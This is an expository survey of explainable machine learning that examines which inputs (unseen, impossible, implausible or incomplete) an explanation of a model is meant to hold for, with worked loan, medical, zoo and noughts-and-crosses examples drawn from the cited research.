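# How far an explanation of a model should hold: unseen, impossible, implausible and incomplete inputs

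## What does an explanation claim, and about which inputs?

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account a person can follow of why the model gives its outputs. Models that score loan applicants or read medical scans use thousands or billions of learned numbers, too many for anyone to understand by looking at them. Researchers have therefore devised shorter accounts, such as rules, scores for each input feature, simpler stand-in models, examples of what would have changed a decision, and maps of the parts of a neural network that do a particular job. Each is a claim about how the model behaves on some set of inputs, but often nobody states which set. Researchers disagree about how wide the set should be. A claim about every conceivable input is hard to establish and may include many cases that never arise, while a claim about only the cases on file may not hold for the next person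 who applies.

### A function with far more inputs than data

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives the standard formal definitions. Each attribute has a domain, which is the set of values it can take. The feature space is the product of those domains, so it contains every combination of values, and a classifier is a function that assigns a class to each point in it. In one worked example, a classifier decides whether an animal is a dolphin from its gills, teeth, beak and length. Three of these attributes have two values and one has three, so the feature space has 24 points, few enough to list in a table.

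Most problems are much bigger. Suppose a bank's model uses five inputs: age (18 to 100), years in the present job (0 to 60), monthly income in steps of €100 up to €20,000, debts in steps of €1,000 up to €100,000, and payments missed in the past two years (0 to 24). These make about 2.6 billion combinations. A bank with 100,000 past customers has seen at most one in 25,000 of them, and those customers cluster, since income tends to rise with age and missed payments with debt. Real records lie in a small region that researchers call the data manifold. Outside it the model still returns an answer, but nobody has compared that answer with an outcome.

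One applicant whom the model refuses is 34, has spent six years in her job, earns €2,800 a month, owes €9,000 and has missed three payments. If her income were €2,900, her record might match no past customer exactly. It would then be unseen, meaning that it is possible and quite ordinary but absent from the data behind the model or the explanation. If she had spent 40 years in her present job, the record would be impossible, because she is only 34. An implausible record could occur but hardly ever does, such as that of a 19-year-old who earns €20,000 a month and has missed 24 payments. If the applicant leaves the income box blank, her record is incomplete. Strictly speaking, the model is undefined for such a record, because a record with a gap is not a point in feature space. Somebody has to fill the gap, or count "missing" as a value, before the model can be applied.

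A record counts as impossible only relative to stated constraints, and as implausible only relative to a chosen threshold. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, separates records that break a physical rule, such as a working week of more than 168 hours, from records that a dataset's compilers merely left out. The census data in Burger's tests, for example, contain nobody aged 16 or under, although 15-year-olds exist.

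### The validity domain

The validity domain of an explanation is the set or distribution of inputs on which its author means the claim about the model to be true. It becomes visible once the explanation takes this form:

*For all (or most) inputs x in D, this statement about the model is true.*

D is the validity domain. In the loan case, the statement might be that the model refuses anyone with three or more missed payments. A reader should interpret this statement quite differently if D is the bank's files than if D is everyone who may ever apply. The usual choices for D run roughly from narrow to wide.

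| Validity domain D | In the loan case | Problem inputs inside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One record | This applicant | None |
| A small neighbourhood | Records whose figures lie close to hers | Unseen records, and implausible or impossible ones if nothing keeps them out |
| A dataset | The 100,000 past customers | A few odd but real profiles |
| The data distribution | Everyone who might apply, weighted by how often such people do | Unseen records; implausible profiles with hardly any weight |
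| All records that satisfy the constraints | Every combination that breaks no stated rule | Unseen records and implausible profiles, on equal terms |
| The whole feature space | All 2.6 billion combinations | Unseen, implausible and impossible ones |

Incomplete records fall outside all six unless "missing" counts as a value.

The order is only rough because a neighbourhood can include inputs outside the wider domains. Burger added random Gaussian noise to five numerical attributes of real census records, and about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical rule. Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses. For a person with zero of both, noise pushes each figure below zero half the time, so at least one goes negative three times out of four. Drawing from the 150 nearest real records instead produced no violations.

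A claim about one record is the safest choice, but it is close to useless on its own because readers draw wider conclusions from it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe a doctor who sees which features drove a patient's score and takes them as a guide to what would happen if someone acted on them. This is a conclusion about other inputs, and Günther and colleagues prove that for several popular methods such conclusions are not safe unless the reader also knows that the model is simple in some stated sense, such as being a decision tree of limited depth.

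The choice between "all" and "most" also matters, because "most" requires a way of counting inputs. An anchor is a rule that defines a box in feature space where most records get the same decision as the one under study. Its coverage is the chance that a random record falls in the box, and its precision is the share of records in the box that get the same decision, so both depend on how common different records are. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, count by volume instead. They look for a box in which a simple model agrees with the complex one, within a tolerance, on at least 99% of the space, so a part of the box with no records counts as much as an equally large part with many. Even 99% can be a much weaker claim than 100%. Günther and colleagues show that if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with precision 1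 rules out some patterns of decisions on test records, but one with precision below 1 rules out none on any finite set of them, because the exceptions might fall on exactly those records.

### Where the domain sits in five kinds of explanation

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of a record's own attribute values that guarantees the decision. For example, three missed payments and €9,000 of debt might be enough for refusal, whatever else the form contains. The domain is the set of records over which this guarantee must hold. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study versions in which the domain is the whole feature space, the records that satisfy the constraints, or a sample. Leaving out impossible records can shorten the reason, since fewer records remain that could share those values but receive a different decision.

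A feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. They divide up the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for a reference group, so the explanation's domain is implicit in the choice of group. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, trained a credit model on ten variables and explained its prediction for one applicant three times, using a different reference group each time. When the group was all applicants, or those who had repaid, monthly income mattered most. When it was those who had defaulted, income mattered less than a history of payments 90 days late and the share of available credit in use, and the score for credit use changed sign. All three sets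 of scores are correct, but each explains the prediction's difference from a different average.

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the model under study, sometimes everywhere but usually around one record. LIME (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) makes copies of the record with random parts switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The copying procedure and the weights therefore determine which inputs the explanation covers, but the finished explanation shows neither. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that LIME and seven other methods, several of them feature attributions, all fit a linear model around a record and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem: if the simple model cannot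 match the complex one everywhere, then for any explanation that works in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst error any single simple model could achieve over all inputs. An explanation can therefore be called the best only for a specified neighbourhood.

Some methods report the domain as part of the output. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) looks for the largest cube around a record in which an existing explanation stays faithful. Its algorithm samples points in a cube, enlarges the cube if it finds no violation and shrinks it if it finds one, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Havasi and colleagues prove that in the worst case even approximating their largest box takes a number of model queries on the order of the number of ways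 to choose half the features, which is 252 for ten features and about 155 million for thirty. They therefore use a faster method that finds a large box, though not necessarily the largest.

A counterfactual is a changed version of a record that would receive a different decision. For example, the bank would have lent to an applicant if she had missed one payment instead of three. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that the literature has no single definition. If a counterfactual can be any record with a different outcome, it covers only one point. If it must be the nearest such record, it also implies that every record closer to the applicant's own gets the same decision she got, so D is a whole ball around her record. Günther and colleagues point out that, in practice, search programs find a close record without guaranteeing that it is the closest. The applicant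 may well assume that it is the closest anyway.

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components that researchers say produces a given behaviour. To check this, they ablate the other components, replacing their signals with something uninformative, and see whether the behaviour survives. The behaviour has a name, such as "addition", but D is the dataset of prompts used in the test. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits on prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about one box. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list recovered 0.93 of the full model's behaviour on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Of 136 pairs of variants of the same task, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant too.

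### One number, and what it averages over

For an explanation that makes predictions of its own, the usual test is a faithfulness loss. Write f for the model, g for the explanation and μ for a distribution of inputs:

L(g, f; μ) = the average, over x drawn from μ, of (g(x) − f(x))²

A lower loss is better, and zero means the explanation agrees with the model wherever μ puts any weight. Some papers call this loss fidelity. μ is the validity domain with weights attached, and the loss depends on it as much as on g. Suppose the squared error is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.40 on the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049, which is low even though a squared error of 0.40 is a gap of about 0.63 in probability. In the high-error region, the model might put the risk of default at 80% while the explanation puts it at 17%. In a town where half the applicants come from that region,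 the loss would rise to 0.205 with the same model and explanation.

Burger measured this effect on a small artificial problem. For each of 50 points near a neural network's decision boundary, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 noisy copies of the point and tested it on 4,500 fresh ones. The mean squared error was 0.0536 overall, but 0.1094, about twice as high, within a distance of 0.3 from the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test copies fell that close, so they had little effect on the overall average. This is a hard test for the surrogate, because the points lie near the boundary and the fit, unlike LIME's, gave no extra weight to nearby copies. But for any surrogate, the overall error is an average of the regional errors, weighted by the share of test copies in each region.

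It also limits what one can infer from a good score. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a circuit faithful on a distribution of prompts is faithful on any subset of them, to the same tolerance. This is true if faithful means close on every prompt, but not if it means close on average, as the 0.049 example shows. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance of the full network's for every input in a region Z, typically a set of small balls around chosen inputs. They use a verification program to prove this, and the proof covers only inputs in Z. In their tests on image models, circuits found by sampling stopped being faithful under even infinitesimal changes to the input.

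### Who is asking

The choice of D depends partly on what the explanation is for. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) sorts the people who need explanations into developers, validators such as auditors, operators, and the subjects of decisions. *GFGE* (2026) distinguishes a developer inspecting data quality from an affected user who asks why an outcome occurred or what could change it.

The refused applicant cares about her own record and the changes she could really make to it. European law gives her some claim to an answer. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a dispute between a customer and the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet, that the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". An explanation that is true of the average customer but false of her would hardly be adequate. A developer may want an explanation that covers a much wider range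 of inputs, including impossible records, because a fault elsewhere in the software can give the model a negative age, which it will still score.

An auditor needs an explanation to hold for everyone the model will be used to assess, and must also consider who chose the data. Woźnica and colleagues altered a heart-disease dataset while keeping each variable's distribution nearly the same. The change removed a steady trend from a plot of the model's average output against one variable. Anyone who supplies both the model and the test data could exploit this. A safety researcher often cares most about out-of-distribution inputs, of a kind the training data almost never contained, because they may reveal faults that never appear on familiar inputs. An explanation checked only on ordinary records has not been tested on those inputs.

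## Does an explanation drawn from known records hold for unseen ones?

The bank can find a reason for a refusal in two ways. It can analyse the model to find values that force a refusal whatever else the form contains, or it can search its files for a combination of values that the model has refused every time it appeared. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls the first kind of explanation "model-aware", because it comes from the model's logic, and the second "model-agnostic", because it comes from a sample of the model's behaviour. Either way, the applicant might read that three missed payments and €9,000 of debt were enough for refusal. But if that reason came from the files, the next applicant with the same missed payments and debt may still get the loan.

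### Sufficient in the sample, insufficient outside it

A decision can have more than one sufficient reason. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a college that admits applicants who passed its entrance exam and who also have a previous application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience. Passing and having applied before is one sufficient reason for his admission, and passing and having work experience is another.

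In general, let κ be the classifier, x the record, E a set of x's attribute values and D a set of records. E is sufficient over D if

*κ(y) = κ(x) for every record y in D that has all the values in E.*

A sufficient reason must also be minimal, so removing any value from E would make it fail this condition. D is the entire feature space for a whole-space reason, and a sample, such as the training data or the bank's files, for a dataset-based reason.

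Cooper and Amgoud show the difference with a classifier that has four binary features, f1 to f4. It returns 1 if f1 and f2 are both 1, or if f3 and f4 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The feature space has 16 records, and the sample contains six of them.

| Record | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
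| x4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Over the whole space, there are two sufficient reasons why x5 gets a 1, "f1 = 1 and f2 = 1" and "f3 = 1 and f4 = 1", which are the two halves of the classifier's definition. In the sample, "f3 = 1 and f4 = 1" is still a sufficient reason because neither condition is enough by itself. Record x3 has f3 = 1 and x2 has f4 = 1, but both get a 0. However, "f1 = 1" is now enough by itself, since only x5 and x6 have that value in the sample and both get a 1. The true reason "f1 = 1 and f2 = 1" is therefore no longer minimal, so it no longer counts as a sufficient reason.

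The sample contains no record with f1 = 1 and f2 = 0. One such record is (1,0,0,0), which the model classifies as 0, so "f1 = 1" does not guarantee a 1. Eight of the 16 possible records have f1 = 1, and the model classifies three of those eight as 0.

The same six rows also fit a classifier that returns 1 if f1 is 1, or if f3 and f4 are both 1. For that classifier, "f1 = 1" is a whole-space reason. The table alone cannot distinguish the two classifiers, so someone has to look inside the model or run it on another record.

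A sample can make false guarantees appear true but never rules out a true one, because a set of values that is sufficient over the whole space is sufficient for every record in the sample. A shorter false guarantee can also displace a true one. Adding records does not necessarily fix this. If (1,0,0,0) joins the sample, "f1 = 1" is no longer sufficient and "f1 = 1 and f2 = 1" becomes a reason again. But "f1 = 1 and f3 = 1" and "f1 = 1 and f4 = 1" also become dataset-based reasons, and both are false over the whole space, as (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,1) show.

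### Explanations that contradict each other

False reasons can also conflict. Suppose a model sorts animals into mammals and non-mammals. The explanation for classing a mouse as a mammal is that it feeds its young milk, and the explanation for classing an eagle as a non-mammal is that it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the explanations imply that it is both a mammal and a non-mammal. Cooper and Amgoud call a method coherent if no possible record matches its explanations of two different decisions.

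Whole-space reasons are always coherent, meaning that no record can match reasons for two different decisions. Each reason guarantees its decision for every record it matches, and the model gives each record only one decision. Dataset-based reasons can conflict because the sample may not include a record that matches both. In the six-row example, "f4 = 0" is a dataset-based reason for x1's decision, since x1 and x3 are the only rows with that value and both get a 0. The unseen record (1,0,0,0) matches both this reason and "f1 = 1", the reason for a 1.

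Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) prove in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* that a sample-based method can avoid such conflicts, but not if it must also explain every decision and leave out every value that the sample shows to be unnecessary. Their proof uses three records with two features each. Suppose (0,1) gets class A, (1,0) gets class B and (0,0) gets class C. The only minimal reason for A is "f2 = 1", and the only minimal reason for B is "f1 = 1". The unseen record (1,1) matches both, so the two reasons contradict each other. A sample-based method must therefore leave some decisions unexplained, accept contradictions or give longer reasons than the sample requires. Amgoud and colleagues recommend longer reasons, arguing that the law may entitle people to an explanation and that erroneous explanations do harm.

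They then identify every method that explains all the decisions in a sample without contradiction. Each method takes its explanations from a collection of reasons that are sufficient in the sample. The collection has at least one reason for every record, and no two reasons for different decisions can match the same record. The sample itself is one such collection, in which each record is its own explanation, but this is useless despite being coherent.

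A better option is to collect every set of values that is sufficient in the sample and keep those that conflict with no other. Amgoud and colleagues call these explanations irrefutable. They tried the method on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, assuming a model that classifies all of them correctly. The reasons based on the dataset alone were short: an antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and a crow is a bird because it has feathers. These reasons conflict because an animal could conceivably have both features, though none in the dataset does. The irrefutable explanation they found for the antelope uses 14 of the 16 features, including having a tail, not being venomous and not living in water, and dropping any one of the 14 would make it refutable.

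The name "irrefutable" is also too strong. Another of their examples is a classifier that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. If the sample contains only (0,0) and (0,1), then "f2 = 0" is an irrefutable explanation for a decision of 0, because nothing in the sample conflicts with it. But the unseen record (1,0) also has f2 = 0, and the classifier returns 1 for it.

The other option is to explain a surrogate. Amgoud and colleagues fit a decision tree that agrees with the model on every record in the sample, which is always possible, and then find whole-space reasons for the tree. This gives short explanations that do not conflict. For example, the antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow is a bird because it has feathers and does not give milk. But these explanations are of the tree, and the model could differ from it on unseen records. A model that calls every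 feathered animal a bird could agree with the tree on all 101 animals and still disagree about an unseen animal that has feathers and gives milk. Coherence is a useful check, since two conflicting explanations cannot both be true of the model, but a coherent set of explanations can still be wrong about unseen records.

### What a whole-space guarantee costs

Dataset-based reasons are quick to compute. A program starts with the complete record, which is always sufficient, and tries to drop each value in turn. It leaves a value out if every sample record that matches the remaining values gets the same decision. With n features and m records, one such check takes on the order of mn comparisons. The program makes n checks, so the total time is O(mn²), which means that it grows no faster than m times the square of n. For the bank's five inputs and 100,000 customers, this comes to about 2.5 million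 comparisons. The program needs only the model's decisions on those customers, so it also works for a black box, a model whose inner workings the bank cannot inspect.

Guaranteeing that a candidate reason holds for every possible record requires a black-box model's answer for each record that matches the reason. If the reason is three missed payments and €9,000 of debt, about a million combinations of age, income and years in the job remain, and the bank could try them all. But if a model has 100 yes/no features and the reason fixes ten of them, 2⁹⁰ combinations remain, more than 10²⁷.

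If the bank can inspect the model, a program can reason about many inputs at once, but testing a candidate is still co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is a single record that matches the candidate but gets a different decision. A "yes" answer means that no such record exists, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that can show this in every case. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. No known method solves all its cases in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, and such a method would settle whether P equals NP.

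This describes the worst case, and many real models are easier. In a decision tree, for instance, a program can follow each branch that leads to a different decision and check whether the candidate's values block it. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) lists several kinds of model for which finding a sufficient reason takes only polynomial time, including decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotone classifiers (whose output never falls when an input rises). Random forests are hard to explain in theory, but programs that solve logic problems do it efficiently in practice. Medium-sized and large neural networks were still difficult to explain this way in 2024.

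Marques-Silva has little patience with the cheap alternative, and cites a series of results since 2019 in which model-agnostic methods gave explanations that were false of the model. But he also concedes that whole-space reasons can be too long for a person to take in. A reason has to list enough values to rule out every exception, including exceptions that no real applicant would ever present. Researchers have tried to shorten reasons by guaranteeing the decision only for records close to the one under study, and by tolerating rare exceptions. (Excluding impossible records also helps, and the next section takes this up.)

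### A guarantee near the record

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that gets a different output from the original. Many programs test how robust a neural network is by searching for such inputs. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows how to use these programs to produce explanations. The user chooses a distance, and the method starts with every feature fixed at the record's own value. It then frees one feature at a time and uses the robustness checker to find out whether any input within that distance of the record, with the remaining features still fixed, gets a different decision. If one does, the method puts the feature back into the explanation; otherwise the feature stays free.

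The checker must be sound, meaning every adversarial example it reports is genuine, and complete, meaning it finds one whenever one exists. The result is then a sufficient reason for all inputs within the chosen distance. Recent work on neural networks, such as *FAME* (2026), uses this restricted definition.

| | Sample of m records | Within a chosen distance | Whole feature space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
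| What the method needs | The model's decisions on the sample | A robustness checker that can analyse the model | A model open to analysis, or its decision on every matching record |
| Testing a candidate | O(mn) time | One query to the checker | co-NP-complete |
| Finding one minimal reason | O(mn²) time | n queries to the checker | About n queries to a logic solver |
| Where the reason may fail | Any record outside the sample | Any record farther away | Nowhere, for this model |

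A single query can be slow, because checking a neural network is NP-hard in general, even within a small distance. A minimal reason may not be the shortest one, since the result can depend on the order in which the method frees the features. Finding the shortest reason for a neural network is harder still.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations were shorter when they only had to hold close to a known record. It tested a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, using a network that adds up the outputs of smaller networks, one for each feature and one for each pair of features. With a radius of 0.1, which let each continuous feature move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, the certified explanations fixed 29.1% of the features on average, or about four. When the guarantee had to cover the whole admissible space,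 they fixed 61.2%, or about eight. The average computing time also rose from 131 to 303 seconds per patient, and the number of test cases solved fell from all 61 to 60.

These percentages are probably higher than necessary because Refaeli and colleagues saved time by using a stricter condition than ordinary sufficiency. Under this condition, a feature that feeds several of the smaller networks may take a different value in each. But explanation size also roughly doubled, from 27.1% to 53.5%, on the cases that a slower method could solve using the ordinary condition. The "whole admissible space" includes only values of each continuous feature between the lowest and highest in the training data, so even the longer explanations do not cover a patient older than any in that data.

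The shorter explanations cover very few other patients. The dataset has five continuous features. If these were independent and normally distributed, only about three in a million people would be within a tenth of a standard deviation of an exactly average patient on all five. So a guarantee at this radius is useful when a measurement is slightly misread, but it almost never applies to a new patient.

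### What held-out records can promise

A rule that is right for 99% of the future applicants it applies to may be good enough for the bank. The bank can test for this without analysing the model. It sets aside some records, finds a rule using the others, and checks the rule on the set-aside records it applies to.

Let p be the rule's error rate, meaning the chance that a new matching record gets a different decision. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, call this the precision error. The chance that k matching records contain no exception is

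*(1 − p)ᵏ.*

If p is 1% and k is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rule with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time. So if 300 matching held-out records contain no exception, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general the bound is about 3/k, which is roughly 10% for 30 records and 0.1% for 3,000. In the six-row example, only two records matched "f1 = 1". Even if they had been held out, finding no exception in them would show only that the error rate was below about 78%.

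The strength of the test depends on how many records match the rule. If one customer in 50 matches, the bank needs about 15,000 held-out customers to get 300 matches. Short rules are easier to test, because each extra condition reduces the number of matches. The antelope's 14-feature explanation would be almost impossible to test this way, since so few animals fit it. The bank can use any batch of genuine applications once the model has scored them. It doesn't have to wait to see who repays, because the test compares the rule with the model's decisions.

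The 1% figure also assumes that the bank didn't choose the rule by looking at the held-out records. With 16 features, a record has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets of values that could serve as a rule. If the bank tries them all on the same records and picks one without exceptions, that rule may have passed by luck. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) addresses this problem for surrogate models. It distinguishes a surrogate's agreement with the model on a set of examples from its probability of agreeing on a new one, and gives the number of examples needed to infer the second from the first. That number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A simple version of the calculation divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake equally among all the candidates. With 65,536 candidates, 300 matching records without an exception bound the error at about 4.6%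 instead of 1%, and a 1% bound requires about 1,400 records. With only the bank's five features, there are 32 candidates, and about 640 records are enough.

Some guarantees apply only on average. Koriche and colleagues use a constraint solver to find a short rule with the fewest errors on a sample of the model's decisions. In their experiments, these rules were more precise than anchors. But their theorem bounds only the average precision error over the records that might need explaining. If that average is 1%, as many as one record in ten could have an explanation that is wrong 10% of the time, and an applicant cannot tell whether her record is one of them.

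All these bounds assume that new records come from the same distribution as the test records. When an explanation is fitted to artificial copies of a record, that distribution is the one the copies were drawn from. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) calculates how many copies are enough for a linear explanation. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For a fixed limit on the explanation's weights, it is the same whether the copies are spread evenly over the input space or lie close to the record. However, the guarantee covers only further copies from the same generator, which may not resemble future applicants.

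Real held-out customers are a better guide until the mix of applicants changes, for example because the bank opens a branch in another town or a recession begins. Even without such a change, the test can miss a small group altogether. Suppose that recent immigrants make up 0.5% of the applicants who match a rule, and that the rule is wrong for all of them. The chance that 300 matching records include none of them is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, and in that case the test would miss the error. The bank's statement that the error rate is below 1% would be correct even though the explanation was false for everyone in that group. A test over the whole feature space would have rejected the rule, because it allows no exceptions.

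## Should an explanation cover records that cannot exist?

A guarantee over the whole feature space has to hold even for applicants who could never exist. If nobody starts work before the age of 15, an applicant's years in her present job cannot exceed her age minus 15. This rule alone makes about a third of the bank's 2.6 billion combinations impossible.

Covering impossible records can make an explanation longer. Suppose a model approves a loan for anyone who is over 25 and has spent at least ten years in the same job. It approves a 40-year-old with 12 years in her job. Over the whole input space, the sufficient reason is her age together with her 12 years in the job. The 12 years are not enough alone, because the model would refuse a 20-year-old who also had 12 years in a job. But that person would have started work there at eight. If the explanation only has to cover possible records,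 the 12 years are enough.

The whole-space definition is still in use, for example in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which explains models that classify graph nodes. Marques-Silva favours whole-space reasons but lists their inclusion of unrealistic inputs as a possible criticism, giving the example of an elephant with wings.

### Treating the model as undefined

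In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) propose treating a classifier as undefined on every record that breaks a constraint. The software still returns an answer for such a record, but the explanation does not cover it. The definition of a sufficient reason stays the same, except that D is now the set of records that satisfy the constraints.

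The shortest reason under this definition is never longer than the shortest one over the whole space. Any whole-space reason is still sufficient under the constraints, as it is in a sample, but some of its values may no longer be needed. Dropping any values that are not needed leaves a constrained reason contained in the original.

Gorji and Rubin show that if impossible records count as negative cases, the reason for a positive decision has to list enough values to rule them all out, because each one is an exception. If the records are left undefined, they can't be exceptions, so the reason doesn't have to rule them out.

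One of their examples is a company that decides which computer science graduates to interview. Its model looks at whether each student took Logic, Knowledge Representation, Probability and Artificial Intelligence. One student took only Logic and Knowledge Representation. If the explanation must hold for every combination of courses, the reason for her interview is that she took both. But the university requires every student to take Probability or Logic, Artificial Intelligence requires Probability, and Knowledge Representation requires Artificial Intelligence or Logic. Under these rules, every student who takes Knowledge Representation gets an interview, so that course alone is a sufficient reason.

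Gorji and Rubin also tried the method on two decision trees trained on existing datasets. One, trained on 6,945 cases from a clinical trial, predicts how patients recover from a head injury. Its constraints come from how the data are coded. Age, for example, is split into seven bands, each with its own yes/no variable, and exactly one of the seven must be "yes". For one patient with a favourable prediction, the only whole-space reason had four conditions: the age was not in band 6, the age was not in band 7, the motor response was in category 5, and the pupils were in category 1. The constraints allowed a reason with three conditions, in which "age in band 1" replaced the two negative age conditions. The longer reason also remained valid, and it applies to more patients because it covers five age bands instead of one. If impossible records had counted as unfavourable, the reason would have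 needed to fix all 25 variables that encode categories.

The other tree predicts whether X won a finished game of noughts and crosses. Gorji and Rubin explained its answer for a board with three Xs along the top row and an O in each bottom corner. They found 8 reasons over the whole space, 11 when they excluded boards with both marks in one square, and 46 when they also required X to move first and the players to alternate. So constraints can produce many more reasons, even though they never make the shortest one longer.

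One of the 46 reasons is that the bottom-right corner holds an O while the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty. This implies that X won. Every line through that corner includes an empty square, so O would need three more marks to win elsewhere. O would then have four marks and X at least four, but only six squares can be full. The game wasn't a draw either, because it is over and the board still has empty squares. But this is an odd explanation of a win by three Xs in a row, since it doesn't mention an X.

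### Redundant and superfluous reasons

Cooper and Amgoud argue that excluding impossible records solves only part of the problem. They distinguish integrity constraints, which rule out combinations such as a pregnant man, from dependency constraints, by which some values imply others, as being pregnant implies being female. Both examples express the same fact, but an explanation method can use it in two ways. It can remove pregnant men from the validity domain, as Gorji and Rubin do, and it can also recognise that any reason that applies to women applies to everyone who is pregnant.

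Suppose a classifier returns 1 for anyone who is female or pregnant. A pregnant woman then has two sufficient reasons for her 1, "female" and "pregnant". Both are minimal, but "pregnant" is redundant because "female" already covers everyone who is pregnant.

Constraints can also produce a reason based on a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when f1 is 0, and ignores f2. If every record is possible, the only reason (0,0) gets a 1 is "f1 = 0". But if (1,0) is impossible, (0,0) is the only possible record with f2 = 0, so "f2 = 0" also guarantees a 1. Cooper and Amgoud call this second reason superfluous. It is logically correct, but only because f2 = 0 never occurs without f1 = 0.

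The number of superfluous reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a classifier with ten yes/no features returns the value of f10, and in every possible record f10 is 1 exactly when at least five of the other nine features are 1. For a record of ten 1s, the obvious reason for the output is "f10 = 1". But any five of the other features being 1 also guarantees that f10 is 1, which adds 126 superfluous reasons, one for each way to choose five features from nine. (Cooper and Amgoud's formula would give 252, because it counts choices from all ten.) With 20 features and a threshold of ten, there would be 92,378 superfluous reasons.

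### Keeping the reasons that cover most

Cooper and Amgoud's remedy compares reasons by the possible records they cover. It first removes the impossible records, then considers every set of values from the record being explained that guarantees the decision among the rest. A set's coverage is the group of possible records that match it. If one set covers everything another covers and more, it strictly subsumes the other, and the method discards the narrower set.

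| Classifier and record | Valid reason | Possible records it covers | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Female or pregnant", for a pregnant woman | Female | All women | Yes |
| | Pregnant | Pregnant women | No |
| "Not f1", for (0,0) | f1 = 0 | (0,0) and (0,1) | Yes |
| | f2 = 0 | (0,0) | No |
| "f10", for ten 1s | f10 = 1 | 256 records | Yes |
| | Any five of the other nine are 1 | 16 records | No |

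Some of the surviving sets may contain unnecessary values, so a further step keeps only the minimal ones. If several of these cover exactly the same records, the method picks one to represent the group.

The coverage test makes explanations harder to compute. Showing that a candidate fails the test means finding a rival with wider coverage and then proving that the rival is sufficient, and proving sufficiency is already a co-NP-complete problem. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the coverage test is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that generalises NP and co-NP. Problems at this level have the form "for every rival, is there a record that disqualifies it?", and computer scientists generally believe that they are harder than those in co-NP. For a model with n features, finding one explanation takes at most n of these tests.

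Comparing coverage only within a sample takes much less computation, on the order of m²n² steps for m records and n inputs. For the bank's 100,000 customers and five inputs, this is about 250 billion steps, compared with 2.5 million for an ordinary dataset-based reason. But explanations produced this way can again contradict each other on unseen records.

Wide coverage is also an imperfect guide to which features a model uses. Suppose a second model checks whether at least five of the first nine features are 1, and never reads f10. On every possible record it makes the same decision as the model that reads only f10. The coverage method therefore gives the same explanation, "f10 = 1", and discards the 126 reasons that describe what the second model does. This happens because Gorji and Rubin deliberately require that reasons not depend on the model's answers for impossible records. Two models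 that agree on all possible records must then receive the same explanations, even if they use different features. To find out which features a black-box model reads, a developer would have to give it some impossible records.

### Learning constraints from data

All of this requires knowing the constraints, which Marques-Silva notes are usually unknown. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, try to learn them from the training data. Their program removes the outcome column, then treats each remaining feature in turn as the target. It looks for short if-then rules with no exceptions in the data, such as "if a person is a husband, he is married". It then uses these rules as constraints when searching for a sufficient reason.

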